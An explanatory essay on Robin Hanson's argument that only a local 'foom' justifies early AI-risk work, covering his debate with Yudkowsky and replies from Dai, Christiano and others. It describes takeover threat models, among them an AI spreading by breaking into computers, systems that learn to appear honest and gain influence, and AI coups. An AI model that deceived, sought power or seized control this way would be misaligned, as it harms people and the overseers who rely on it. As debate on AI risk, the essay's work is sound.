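# Robin Hanson's 2017 argument that only a "foom" justifies heavy work on AI risk now

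## What is a foom, and why did Hanson think it unlikely?

"Foom" is an informal name for a local intelligence explosion. In a foom, one artificial intelligence (AI) project that is small on a world scale becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined within hours to months. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since 2008 that a foom is unlikely. In August 2017 he concluded on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that unless a foom might happen soon, society has little reason to put great effort into AI risk yet. AI risk here means the danger that future advanced AI will escape human control or turn out hostile to people.

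Most of Hanson's reasoning goes back to a debate with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Both wrote for the blog Overcoming Bias in 2008 and argued about foom there from June to December. In June 2011 they debated it live at the trading firm Jane Street. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 after it. MIRI collected the posts and a transcript of the live debate in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

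Hanson and Yudkowsky agreed on a good deal. In November 2008 Hanson wrote that machine intelligence would more likely than not arrive within a century, that its impact and risk would be almost unprecedented, and that some people should be working on how to make it friendly. They disagreed most about how likely a single hand-written AI was to go, suddenly and without warning, from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put the chance below 1% and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

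### The definition

In Hanson's 2017 description, a foom begins with one AI system and a small supporting team, whose combined resources are tiny by world standards. The team finds a big innovation in the system's architecture, by which Hanson meant any single design change with large consequences. This improves the system so much that it and the team quickly find several related innovations, which improve it further. Hanson also thought a foom could start when the system crosses some natural threshold, or reaches a scale at which its abilities grow far out of proportion to its size.

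Meanwhile, everyone else improves much less, including the other AI teams. The system ends up more effective than the whole outside world at one or more key tasks. That task might be theft (taking resources from others and stopping others from taking them back) or innovation (getting better at improving its own abilities). Either advantage lets it gather resources until it outweighs the rest of the world economy. Hanson compared its position to that of the first team to build an atomic bomb, if that team could also have conquered the world with it.

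For Hanson, a foom requires a team that starts out small to become vastly better at improving its own system than everyone else put together, including rival AI teams. Someone can believe that machines will soon be far smarter than people without believing in a foom. Even a world economy of smart machines that grows many times faster than today's would not qualify.

"Local" is therefore the important word. A questioner at Jane Street asked whether a faster rise from below human ability to far above it would make a local outcome more likely. Hanson agreed that it would if every other speed stayed the same, but added that the project's pace has to be compared with that of the world around it. If small improvements appear every day and everyone shares them, the whole world advances quickly and no group gets far ahead. Development is local when one group doubles its abilities with no outside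 input.

### Yudkowsky's case

Yudkowsky began by distinguishing a process that makes improvements from the things it improves. Natural selection produced cats, but cats did not change how natural selection works. People built science and industry with brains whose basic wiring stayed the same. A few inventions, such as sexual reproduction in biology and science among humans, did speed up the improving process itself, and Yudkowsky held that these rare cases mark the great epochs of history. He argued that an AI able to rewrite its own code would speed up the process routinely, since every improvement to its design would also make it a better designer.

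Yudkowsky (2008), in *Hard Takeoff*, illustrated the effect with a bond. If an investor spends the interest, total returns grow linearly, y = mt, where t is time and m a constant. If the investor instead buys more bonds with the interest, returns grow in proportion to what has already accumulated, dy/dt = my, which gives the exponential y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky did not think a real AI would follow this equation, or any other that could be written down in advance. He predicted only that a self-reinforcing process should either stall, because each improvement fails to produce the next, or grow explosively. Progress at a pace comfortable for humans would require a law of diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, which he thought was an improbably narrow "keyhole".

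One reader objected in the comments that m can take any value, so the equation doesn't distinguish slow growth from fast. Another asked how Yudkowsky, who disclaims quantitative forecasts, could favour a takeoff of a day over one of six months. He answered that judging the size of a keyhole is easier than plotting a path through it, and that the speeds humans would call moderate are a small part of the possible range. The first objection still seems mathematically right to me, since reinvestment changes the shape of the curve but doesn't determine its speed.

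Yudkowsky cited human origins as evidence that intelligence can jump. Chimpanzees share about 95% of human DNA, and the human brain is only about three times the size expected of a primate with our build, yet no number of chimpanzees could match one human scientist. He took this as a hint that general intelligence has a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful once its last gear is fitted. He called it only a light suggestion, because the two lines separated long enough ago for many smaller changes to accumulate. He also expected hardware to make any jump sharper. Ancestral brains grew about fivefold in five million years, whereas a successful AI might spread onto five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes, by renting computers or breaking into them.

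All this concerns speed more than locality. Yudkowsky added at Jane Street that AI projects at the time wrote their own code and borrowed little from one another, so they were more like separate species than firms in an economy. Hanson replied that secrets leak in every industry, so teams seldom get far ahead.

### The outside view

Hanson preferred to forecast by the outside view, which means judging a case by the record of similar past cases instead of by a model of its inner workings. His past cases were the arrival of humans, then farming, then industry, the three times in the last few million years when growth suddenly sped up and stayed fast. In his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson noted that each switch took less time than the previous economy had needed to double. He thought another might be due, after which the world economy could double every week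 to every month.

Hanson accepted that growth could be explosive, but the winners' share had shrunk with each past burst of growth. Humans displaced their rivals almost completely. Farming spread about half by farmers taking new land and half by neighbours copying them. Northern Europe gained a large lead from industry, but it still needed trading partners, and others could imitate it. Hanson attributed this trend mainly to information leaking more easily in each era.

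Yudkowsky argued that the outside view did not suit this problem, because it works for cases with similar causes and an AI that redesigns itself would be a new kind of cause. In such cases, he said, people who insist on precedents argue endlessly over which ones count. Hanson granted that three events are a weak guide, and in 2008 he put the chance that the old pattern would not continue at between a quarter and a half. He defended his approach by saying that economists had tested their concepts of growth on many real cases, while Yudkowsky had made up his own.

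One of Hanson's precedents was much closer to a foom. In 1962 the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. Despite an early start on a very powerful technology and a plan for improving itself, the team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of builders and users. Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's self-improvement loop was too weak because better software did not improve his engineers' brains.

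### Hanson's argument about innovation

Hanson gave his fullest short statement of the case in 2014, in response to *Superintelligence*, a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He wrote that intelligence is just the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. Brains do these tasks with many specialised modules that evolution has refined, and computers do them with libraries of software that people have built up over decades. A system that performs well across the full range of tasks probably needs thousands of good modules. To innovate much better than everyone else across that range, it would need much better versions of thousands of modules. Hanson thought building them would take far more work than a project on the scale of the first nuclear weapons or rockets could do.

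The rest of the world is also trying to innovate. A team that improves a module usually sells access to it, which pays for the team's next project and lets others build on the result. A team could keep its discoveries to itself, but then it would give up the revenue it needs to grow.

Hanson treated feedback the same way. He accepted that better software helps people write more software, and that it may speed up hardware too. But if those effects work nearly as well outside the project as inside it, everyone speeds up together and the project gains little ground. A project with a millionth of the world's capacity must double about twenty more times than the rest of the world in the same period to catch up, since twenty doublings multiply a quantity by roughly a million. Yudkowsky's equation describes how one system grows, but a foom depends on the difference between the project's growth rate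 and the rest of the world's.

Hanson doubted, partly from experience, that a single brilliant design could supply that difference. In nine years as an AI researcher, he had never seen one reasonable choice of architecture do hugely better than another, and he thought researchers mostly rediscovered variations on older designs. He also didn't expect much from a project that specialised in innovation, because being much better at learning would mean being better at hundreds of particular kinds of learning.

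Hanson expected superintelligence to develop as industry did, through thousands of inventions and in thousands of places. He imagined someone in the year 1000 who knew that "industry" was coming, that it would be powerful, and that it would involve iron and coal. That person might mistakenly picture a blacksmith forging an industry in his workshop, then waving it about in the town square and commanding everyone to bow.

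The analogy persuades only those who already think intelligence resembles industry. At Jane Street, Hanson had compared intelligence to whatever makes New York a good city, which nobody can find in any one spot. Yudkowsky had compared it to a car, a machine with a design and a function. Human origins do not settle which comparison is better. Hanson attributed humans' lead over other species to culture, which brings little benefit until a species can pass on enough of what it learns, and a great deal after that. He and Yudkowsky could therefore both accept a threshold but disagree about whether it lay in the design of the brain or in the sharing of knowledge.

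Hanson calls the underlying issue lumpiness. Hanson (2018) explained in *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness* that progress is lumpy to the extent that it comes in a few large packages instead of many small ones. A team that finds a big enough lump might jump far ahead of the others. He held that, according to research on innovation in general, most of the value comes from many small advances, though he counted nuclear weapons and the origin of humans as exceptions. A foom would require an exception of this kind, so the general record makes it improbable but doesn't rule it out.

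Hanson was sometimes more confident than the evidence he presented justified. In *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, Muehlhauser (2016) reprinted a passage from Hanson's 2016 book that likened the scenario to a comic-book plot about a super-villain and listed fifteen arguments against it in a single paragraph. A reader complained that the works Hanson cited did not support his claims nearly as strongly as he stated them, and Muehlhauser agreed.

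### Bostrom's book and the field in 2017

Bostrom had described a single project whose system goes from the ability of one human to that of all humanity combined. He thought this would more likely take between minutes and years than decades. He also expected that the first project to do this would dominate, because its rivals would probably trail it by years, as countries had trailed one another in building nuclear weapons and rockets.

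Hanson praised how Bostrom's book treated what would follow a foom and how to respond to one. But he complained that Bostrom mentioned some factors that might raise or lower the odds of a foom without ever arguing that it was likely enough to deserve so much analysis. The point about trailing rivals gives a reason to expect one winner only if the leading project can grow as fast as a foom requires on its own, and Hanson wanted someone to defend that claim. Of the few dozen reviews he found online, only two raised the problem.

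By 2017 AI risk had become a field with its own institutions. According to the *Timeline of AI safety*, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy made it a focus area in 2016, and the Center for Human-Compatible AI opened the same year. In *Changes in funding in the AI safety field*, Farquhar (2017) estimated 2016 spending at about $6.6 million, which was small for a research field but roughly twice the 2015 figure.

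Hanson came back to the subject that summer while revising his book for paperback. He found more work on AI risk than he could keep track of, and many people who called it one of the best ways to do good. As far as he could tell, a foom was still their main reason for urgency. Yet he found almost no recent discussion of how likely one was, and nothing as deep as the 2008 exchange.

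## How does the 2017 post get from an unlikely foom to less work on AI risk now?

Hanson spent little of his August 2017 post on whether a foom is likely, and left the arguments about that for another occasion. Mostly he asked who would need to worry about AI if no foom were coming. His reasoning has five premises and a conclusion, though the numbering is not his:

1. People who create complex organisations and technical systems have good reason to keep control of them. If they lose control, they can lose their investment and face liability and retaliation.
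2. Law, competition, social norms and politics already restrain organisations that are more powerful and smarter than any individual. Outsiders therefore seldom need to watch how others run theirs.
3. Nobody knows much yet about the designs or motives of future AI systems, so society can mostly wait and deal with problems later.
4. A foom could defeat those restraints, because one system would be stronger than everyone who might enforce them. Safety would then depend more on the system's initial design, which is a reason to start early.
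5. Someone might also want early work in order to keep all future generations under the tight control of a current one. Hanson thought this very hard and "not obviously worth solving".

He concluded that society's main reason for concern about AI risk is either foom or this wish to bind all future generations. He wrote that a low estimate of the chance of foom "can imply a much lower social value from working on AI risk ...".

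Hanson's claim is narrower than saying that AI risk doesn't matter. He made an exception for particular projects, since a firm that introduces an advanced system should think about how to control it. He also hedged his conclusion with the words "can imply". How much the value of working on AI risk now falls depends on the stakes and on what people would gain by waiting, and he gave no figures for either.

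### The comparison with organisations

Hanson compared future AI systems with firms, cities and nations. Most of these organisations can do things no individual can, and in that sense are already smarter than the people who live with them, yet none has destroyed the world. Small organisations survive beside large ones, and outsiders can influence and profit from them through elections, boards of directors and voting shares.

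People mostly manage this without approving each action in advance or knowing an organisation's motives in detail. Victims of a rogue firm can sue it or stop dealing with it, bystanders can punish it informally, and political coalitions can shut it out. In 2017, people working on AI risk were considering kill switches, prior approval for an AI's actions, and ways to design AIs that would want to help humanity. Hanson asked why the methods already used on organisations could not keep working.

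Hanson gave more concrete examples in *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (June 2022). If an AI that schedules a taxi firm's cars stops sending them to passengers, the firm will quickly notice and replace it. An AI in charge of a whole firm or an army could do substantial damage before its owners cut off its supplies. But human managers and generals can also stage coups, and Hanson saw no reason to worry more about someone else losing an army to an AI than to a group of people. He thought liability insurance was enough for cars and planes, which can hurt bystanders.

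The comparison works only if those doing the restraining keep up with those they restrain. Hanson made this explicit in *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk*. Paul Christiano is a researcher in AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system's goals and conduct match what its makers or humanity want. Hanson wrote that in a typical world without a foom, when one organisation has advanced abilities, most others have similar ones, including the government and the law, which is not the case in a foom.

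Hanson admitted that the usual methods sometimes fail, citing wars, revolutions, theft and lies. He also said that each generation loses control of the world to the next, and that nobody has ever prevented this. Old people can save for a comfortable retirement, but they no longer rule, and wills and contracts have not changed that.

Someone who finds this unacceptable has a reason to start work on AI control early, even without expecting a foom. Hanson explained why he was unmoved in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI. He argued that human values have already changed enormously and that nothing guarantees human descendants would keep today's values either. A person who fears value drift, meaning gradual change in the values that govern the world, should therefore fear it with or without AI.

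### The Twitter poll

On 4 August 2017, the day after he published the post, Hanson asked his Twitter followers why AI risk might be a priority now. He offered three reasons:

- foom, in which one AI takes over the world;
- value drift, in which the future has bad values by default;
- collapse, in which property rights fail.

Two months later he reported that foom had been the main choice, but gave no percentages. The result fits his impression that a foom was still the usual reason for urgency, but it is weak evidence because people who follow Hanson are not a sample of those who work on AI risk. The three reasons also leave out anyone who simply thinks the research will take a long time.

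### A future without a foom

Some people complained to Hanson privately that he had ignored worries that do not involve a foom. He replied on 1 October 2017 with *An Outside View of AI Control*, which describes a future in which software does almost every job and people work only for fun. The world is mostly peaceful, and innovation comes in lumps no bigger than today's. Nobody ever runs a copy of a human brain on a computer, the possibility Hanson's own book explores. The economy grows much faster than today's, but his first guess was that social changes would speed up together, so methods of controlling software would improve about as fast as the software.

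Most programs in this future have narrow tasks. A program may do such a task badly, or an enemy may seize control of it, but Hanson saw little extra danger in a program doing its task very well, even if nobody understands how. He made an exception for weapons. People who work on AI risk worry more about a system that pursues the wrong goal very effectively. Hanson thought this danger lay mainly in tasks of very wide scope, such as investment, management, law and government, and he expected people to take extra care with those.

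Even there, Hanson expected most losses to fall on the people involved. Customers who let an AI choose their dates may have bad dates, investors who let one make their firm's main decisions may lose money, and citizens who let one tell the police whom to jail may be jailed themselves. These losses are local, though Hanson conceded that "local" covers more and more as people coordinate over larger areas. He also conceded that a faster economy could bring more frequent wars and revolutions, and that people who don't keep up with it would need protectors who do.

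Three days later Hanson added a note saying that he expected waste, not human extermination. Large organisations have agency costs, the losses that result when people who act for others do not fully serve them. He expected advanced software to have agency costs too, but thought that people would still get more of what they want than before.

Hanson thought the work could wait mainly because of history. People have learned to control rulers, firms and government agencies mostly by seeing how real ones behave. Someone 100,000 years ago might have thought carefully about how to control a ruler, but it would have done little good, and people could still work on the problem once rulers existed. The main drawback of waiting is that designs become harder to change. Hanson answered that if control is important enough, people can make the effort to change them.

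The physicist Max Tegmark had just argued the opposite in his book *Life 3.0*. People invented fire, had many accidents, and then invented the fire extinguisher. But Tegmark thought that some technologies would become so powerful that one accident could outweigh all their benefits, and that society already invests more in the safety of nuclear reactors than of mousetraps. Reviewing the book in *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, Hanson doubted that there was any general trend towards needing more precaution. He called nuclear power a particularly bad example because excessive regulation had arguably killed it. But excessive regulation wouldn't show that trial and error would have been safe. His better reply was that a general trend would not be enough for Tegmark, whose argument requires an AI that could kill everyone the first time anything went wrong.

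Hanson suggested two other uses for money that might go to studying AI control. Donors could save it and have more to spend when people understand the problem better. Or they could improve the institutions that control powerful organisations in general, which would help with other problems too. His example was futarchy, his own proposal for a government in which voters choose the goals and betting markets determine which policies to adopt. In his reply to Christiano, he added that savers might later use the money to buy influence over the future.

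### When to start, and with how many people

In 2019 Hanson told AI Impacts that AI would be a big part of the world and would deserve a fair amount of effort at some point. He objected to the timing, because people will know more later and money they save now will have grown.

Hanson asked the interviewers to imagine setting people in the year 1000 to work on nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy. It would have been silly to found a field of research on nuclear conflict then, because building a field takes far less time than the centuries that remained before anyone needed it. The comparison depends on advanced AI also being remote, and Hanson thought it was probably at least a century away. When the interviewers described research that assumed human-level AI might come within twenty years from techniques like those of 2019, he had no objection to the research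 on that assumption, but he thought the assumption unlikely.

Waiting could still be dangerous even if advanced AI is far off on average. Suppose it is two centuries away on average but will arrive all at once, with no earlier steps to show how close it is. It then has a 1-in-200 chance of arriving in any given year. Hanson called this "pretty high" and agreed that people would have to prepare immediately. At that rate, the chance of its arriving within thirty years is about 14%. If AI instead comes through a great many small steps, the quick and slow steps roughly cancel out. The whole process might then take two centuries, give or take 10%, so there would be little reason to worry about AI arriving next year.

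As evidence for small steps, Hanson cited the speed and efficiency of the best locomotives since about 1800, where the biggest jumps made up only a small part of the total improvement. He also said that in every field, the few most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of all citations.

This argument is about how suddenly AI arrives, not whether the advance is local. If a sudden advance reached every large company and government in the same month, no single project would overtake the world, but nobody would have had time to prepare.

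Hanson still wanted some people working on AI risk, because somebody has to keep asking whether the time has come and know enough to judge. He thought 100 people were probably enough for abstract thinking about what might go wrong, and that even 10 might be. He expected most of the useful work to come later, when there were actual designs to examine. Engineers can ask what would happen if a certain pipe in a nuclear plant burst, but only once they have the plans. In the meantime, he suggested, people might set up a system to track progress in AI so that they would know when to start.

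The researchers bothered Hanson less than the much larger number of people who talked about AI risk. He thought too many of the few people who think seriously about the future had settled on this one topic. He would have preferred a book with twenty chapters on different futures, with only one chapter about AI.

He also worried that premature warnings would make people ignore later ones. Enthusiasts had been saying for fifty years that it was time to colonise space, so people might not listen when the time really came. Even if a hundred experts word their warnings carefully, they cannot control what a hundred thousand fans say. If Hanson was right, premature alarm does harm beyond the money spent on it.

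### How unlikely would a foom have to be?

A reader of *Reply to Christiano on AI Risk* asked how confident Hanson was, perhaps 90% or 99%, that nothing like a foom would occur, and pointed out that even a small probability is worth worrying about when the stakes are very high. Hanson accepted part of this argument in the 2019 interview. He said people should divide their effort among possible futures roughly by probability, with some extra for extreme consequences. But he thought nobody could judge how extreme a future would be without exploring it first.

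Neither Hanson nor the reader worked out the trade-off in numbers. The following example is an illustration made up for the purpose, and its figures are not estimates. It compares spending a dollar on AI risk work now with saving it for later, and uses four quantities:

- p is the chance that a foom happens before anyone uses the savings.
- G is what a saved dollar grows into.
- k is how many times more good each dollar does after the wait, because people know more.
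- S is the worth of a dollar of early work if a foom is coming, relative to a dollar spent now if none is.

Assume that saved money is useless after a foom. A dollar spent now is worth S with probability p, and 1 otherwise. A dollar saved is worth nothing with probability p, and Gk otherwise. Spending now is the better choice if

pS + (1 − p) > (1 − p)Gk,

which is the same as

p/(1 − p) > (Gk − 1)/S.

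The table shows how high p must be for spending now to win, if savings earn 5% a year.

| Wait | G | k | Threshold for p if S = 1 | Threshold for p if S = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 4.32 | 3 | 92% | 1.2% |
| 5 years | 1.28 | 1.5 | 48% | 0.09% |

If early work is worth no more in a foom world than in any other, a foom would have to be 92% likely to defeat Hanson's case for waiting thirty years. If early work is worth a thousand times more, a 1.2% chance is enough. Hanson's 2008 estimate was under 1%, and he attributed a figure above 10% to Yudkowsky. Neither estimate referred to a thirty-year period, but if they had, Hanson's would have fallen below the 1.2% threshold and Yudkowsky's above it. If p is exactly 1%, working now and waiting are equally good when S is about 1,200. A low p is therefore not enough to decide whether to wait without some idea of S and of how long the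 wait will be.

S is hard to estimate because it depends on both the stakes and how much early work can achieve. If a foom might kill everyone, the stakes could be millions of times larger than in the local failures Hanson expected. But a dollar of research might do almost nothing to prevent that outcome if nobody yet knows what the system will look like. Hanson's doubts about abstract research are a reason to make S small, though his view that safety in a foom depends more on the initial design is a reason to make it larger.

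In *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (2015), Owen Cotton-Barratt had given another reason for a large S. He argued that people may be investing too little in preparing for AI that comes soon, even if that is relatively unlikely, because there will be no time to address it later. Work on a distant danger can still use money and researchers that only become available later.

A shorter wait also favours spending now, because savings grow less and people learn less. The table exaggerates this effect, since a foom is less likely within five years than within thirty. With S at 1,000, the threshold is roughly 0.04% a year for the long wait and 0.02% a year for the short one, so shortening the wait halves the yearly risk that would justify spending now, rather than cutting it to a thirteenth, as it seems to from the table.

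In more detailed models, the best amount to spend now also depends heavily on the expected arrival date. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models donors who decide once a decade how much of their capital to spend before the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. If the median arrival date is 100 years away, their best plan is to spend nothing for fifty years and about 1% a year after that. If it is ten years away, they should spend 5% a year from the start. Hanson's advice to wait is close to the best plan in this model for someone with his timelines.

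In *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, Cook and Corlouer (2022) considered median dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050 for AGI's arrival and allowed for diminishing returns. They found that funders should spend 5% to 35% of their capital a year, when the actual rate was at most 3%. They also added a "fire alarm", a signal shortly before AGI arrives that lets funders spend the rest of their money in time. This greatly improved the chance of success but also raised the best rate of early spending. A tracking system like the one Hanson suggested may therefore be valuable without being a reason to save more.

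In both models, AGI arrives on a single date, and the outcome depends on the work done by then. Neither model requires one small project to outgrow the rest of the world. Hanson could accept the mathematics and still reject the advice, because he expected AI to arrive gradually, leaving time to correct mistakes. But a reader who expects a single decisive date has a reason to spend early even if the whole world reaches AGI together.

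## Are there reasons to work on AI risk early that do not need a foom?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who often writes about alignment, drafted a reply to Hanson in August 2017 and posted it in 2019 as *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*. Dai listed four reasons for urgency that hold even if the whole world reaches advanced AI together. The reasons are "disjunctive" because any one of them would be enough.

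- **Property rights may fail.** If AIs become far more capable than people, the law may stop protecting what people own, whether or not one project leads.
- **Aligned systems may never catch up.** Giving an AI human values and keeping them from drifting is an extra design constraint, and probably an expensive one. If the first human-level AIs are built without it, systems that have it may be unable to compete.
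- **Control may pass slowly for AIs but fast for people.** Even if property rights hold, AIs' share of the economy might grow too quickly for people to solve the problem before they have little influence left.
- **Superhuman persuasion may come soon after human-level AI.** By the time everyone can see that alignment is hard, superintelligent AIs may be close. They might change people's values through propaganda, cults or philosophical arguments. Dai did not know how he would protect his mind from them without an equally capable AI on his side.

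The point about property rights is an objection to Hanson's premise that law and competition already restrain powerful organisations. By itself it shows only that the stakes are high, since people who saw the danger coming decades ahead could still wait to work on it. The other three points are about timing. Hanson thought people could change a bad design later if control mattered enough, but competition might stop them. He also guessed that methods of control would improve about as fast as AI, and the last two points contradict that guess.

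All four would also change the comparison between spending money now and saving it, because savings are as useless after any other irreversible change as after a foom. Someone who puts the chance of a foom at 1% and the chance of an irreversible change shared by the whole world at 10% should use 11% in that comparison.

One commenter doubted that control would be neglected, because an uncontrollable AI is no use to anyone, but thought full alignment with human values was a different and probably much harder problem. If so, firms will pay for systems that obey their owners but have less commercial reason to pay for full alignment.

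### Can money saved now buy the same research later?

Hanson replied in the comments that waiting makes sense even if things move fast, provided that people get enough warning and can shift resources to the problem in time. He thought that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources people devote to it, and much less on how long they take.

Several commenters disagreed with Hanson. One said that a thousandfold increase in resources had not made scientific fields progress a thousand times faster, possibly because the easy discoveries had already been made, only a few exceptionally talented people mattered, or large fields were hard to coordinate. Another compared alignment to inventing general relativity, and argued that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and that even fifty people of his ability would not have finished fifty times sooner. A third said this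 was the most common view at MIRI.

Someone else guessed that a software team's output equals time multiplied by the logarithm of the number of programmers. On that formula, ten people working for twenty years achieve as much as a hundred people working for ten, with a fifth of the labour. The formula is rough (it gives a lone programmer no output), and its author saw an exception. If the solution is one breakthrough that a small team could make, as with public-key encryption, many teams can try at once and the chance of success grows with their number, so Hanson's rule would be roughly right.

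Dai objected that a researcher who stays out of alignment today does not cause more researchers to appear later. A donor can save money, but Dai expected plenty of funding once the warning signs were clear, and thought it would still be hard to turn that money into qualified researchers. Hanson answered that if nobody can move resources of any kind, there is nothing to debate.

If Dai is right, waiting has a lower return because later dollars go into a more crowded field. In the thirty-year example, saving multiplied a dollar's effect by about thirteen. If crowding makes each later dollar a quarter as useful, the multiple falls to 3.2. If early work is worth a thousand times more in a foom, the minimum chance of a foom needed to justify spending now then falls from 1.2% to about 0.2%. If later dollars are less than a thirteenth as useful, spending now is better even when a foom is impossible.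 This is a real argument for early work, and it assumes nothing about how dangerous AI is except that the research is worth doing.

Dai also gave a reason to start early that would apply even if AGI were a century away. He thought the safest approaches to alignment seemed to require solving hard philosophical problems, which might take a century even if people started now. Ten years' warning would then be far too little. Hanson doubted that philosophy would help much compared with studying real systems later, and Dai asked why the two could not complement each other. Dai's argument directly supports early work, but it is hard to check because nobody knows how long such problems take or whether safety depends on solving them.

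### The best argument or the commonest motive?

Dai objected to Hanson's statement that a foom was still the main reason for concern. Christiano did not think a foom was highly likely, but he considered alignment urgent. Hanson explained that by "main reason" he meant the best argument, and that he was not trying to classify people's motives. Dai replied that this had not been clear, because Hanson's post had included a poll about motives.

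After this clarification, critics who want to refute Hanson have to show that people who worry about AI without expecting a foom have a good argument, not just that such people exist. Dai suggested that AGI might be close enough for work to be worthwhile now, and could not see why Hanson thought this too unlikely to mention. Hanson said that AGI "isn't remotely close". He argued that machines had displaced jobs at a fairly steady rate for at least a century, and that full AGI was far away on that trend. He thought it could come soon only through a huge, foom-like lump of innovation.

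A single large advance could bring AGI forward without belonging to one project. Hanson's job trend is evidence against both early AGI and a foom, but they are still separate possibilities.

Dai conceded that he knew of no really good argument for AGI within the next few decades. As far as he could tell, most people relied on intuition or on surveys of AI researchers. Hanson added that people in most fields ask for more funding, so outsiders should discount such requests. Dai answered that he was not paid for his work on alignment, apart from some small prizes, and that Christiano was spending his own money on other people's research.

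Another commenter argued that people working today should concentrate on a foom if it is as likely as not and if, without one, there would be enough warning to attract ten times as much funding. Latecomers could then handle the case without a foom. This is a reason to start early, but it leaves Hanson's main claim intact because the early work it recommends is about a foom.

### Technologies that allow no first accident

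Tegmark's argument that some technologies are too dangerous for trial and error comes from a book whose central story is a foom, in which a small team's AI redesigns itself four times in five hours. Hanson complained in *Tegmark's Book of Foom* that Tegmark gave little evidence for such an event beyond his suspicion that there are simple ways to build a mind. Tegmark also wanted rigorous answers to questions about ethics and the meaning of life before anyone builds a superintelligence.

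Tegmark's argument about accidents can hold without a foom. Hanson responds about nuclear power but does not address Tegmark's better example, accidental nuclear war. Several rival states have nuclear weapons and none has outgrown the rest of the world, yet one mistake could do more harm than all the benefits of the technology. This is a reason to doubt the premise that society can mostly deal with problems as they appear, and to think that more is at stake even without a foom.

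People must do the work before the first serious accident, but that does not settle when to start. They might still be able to wait until they have a real system to study. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963, years after both had nuclear weapons. No accidental nuclear war happened in the meantime, which may mean that waiting was reasonable or that they were lucky.

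### Christiano's two failures

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, March 2019) describes how AI could lead to disaster without one system suddenly overpowering everyone. It begins with the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not. A machine can learn by trial and error to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, because the result is soon known, but it cannot learn this way to help Bob work out whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants.

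Christiano expected machine learning to widen this gap. Companies would pursue profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, and police forces would reduce complaints by suppressing them. People would correct the targets for a while, but eventually the corrections would become too complicated for people to work out and would depend on automated systems too. People might get richer for some time, and there might be no moment when everyone agreed that things had gone wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind its rivals.

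Christiano's other failure scenario involves AI systems that act to gain influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and such systems can gain influence by performing well. Tests that reward systems for seeming honest would then favour those that are best at appearing honest. The systems would be useful until society reached a point where it could not recover if many of them failed at once. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack might then set off a cascade of failures. Christiano did not know how often training would produce such systems. He found it somewhat reassuring that training changes systems gradually, so developers might get one that does roughly the right thing before it is sophisticated enough to deceive them.

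Hanson's reply, *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), drew on economic research on agency costs. If the person who hires an agent cannot see everything the agent knows and does, the agent can earn extra income, called agency rents. Hanson found it plausible that agency costs grow roughly in proportion to the value of the work, so people would lose more to more capable AIs but also gain more from them. He understood Christiano to be predicting that the losses would grow so much faster than the gains that everyone would end up worse off.

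Economists have found that principal-agent problems are worse when agents can hide more, when results are noisier, and when agents can coordinate more easily. Hanson knew of no research showing that they are worse when agents are smarter, other things being equal. Most models already assume perfectly rational agents, and the losses they predict are usually modest. Hanson imagined a twelve-year-old king or queen choosing advisers, and suspected that the child would do better with more capable ones.

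Critics pointed to real child rulers, such as Edward V of England, who was twelve in 1483 when his protector deposed him and became Richard III. But advisers have deposed adult rulers too, so these examples prove little unless advisers deposed child rulers more often.

A more serious limitation of the economic models is that most assume courts enforce contracts and the principal knows every action the agent could take. Very few include a principal who is less rational than the agent. The research therefore gives little evidence about agents who can outwit both their principals and the courts.

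Christiano replied that he had not predicted unusually large rents, and that ordinary rents would be enough to make AIs, as a group, rich and influential. He compared this with the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict. People could likewise gain wealth from AI and still lose most of their influence over the future, or end up in conflict with a much stronger rival.

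Hanson told AI Impacts in September 2019 that this reply baffled him, because he had thought the agency problem was the whole point. His reading was understandable, since Christiano's post describes companies turning to extortion and theft. The correction matters because research on agency measures how much agents earn and does not cover what they later do with the money. Hanson answered that any large social change may redistribute wealth, and he did not see why AI would do so more suddenly than other changes or require earlier effort.

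Hanson had also argued that even unusually severe agency problems would not justify trying to solve them long before anyone knew the details. Most of Christiano's post is about the stakes, but his point about warnings bears on the timing. He thought society might not respond until a clear failure forced it to, and that people who were good at fixing small failures might never see a medium-sized one. If he is right, the warning Hanson wants to wait for may not come until recovery is impossible.

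### Would AIs combine against people?

Hanson returned to the question in 2022 with *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?*, which compares AI takeovers with coups. He argued that competition would limit the damage, just as rival armies limit what any army can do and workers can leave a bad employer. AIs would compete with other AIs, and people would have AI advisers. He was puzzled that many experts rejected Yudkowsky's scenario yet still considered work on AI risk terribly important, and he asked why early work on control would be especially valuable if progress is not unusually lumpy.

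Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that people such as Christiano fear AI coups without expecting lumpy progress, and that Hanson should say which of their premises was wrong. As a test, he offered his own forecast, *What 2026 looks like* (Kokotajlo, 2021), a detailed story of AI development up to that year. Hanson read it and saw nothing in it that required preparation. Kokotajlo said the catastrophe would come after the story ended, probably in 2027 or 2028. AI systems good at planning, persuasion and programming would gain power slowly at first, then quickly as they sped up research.

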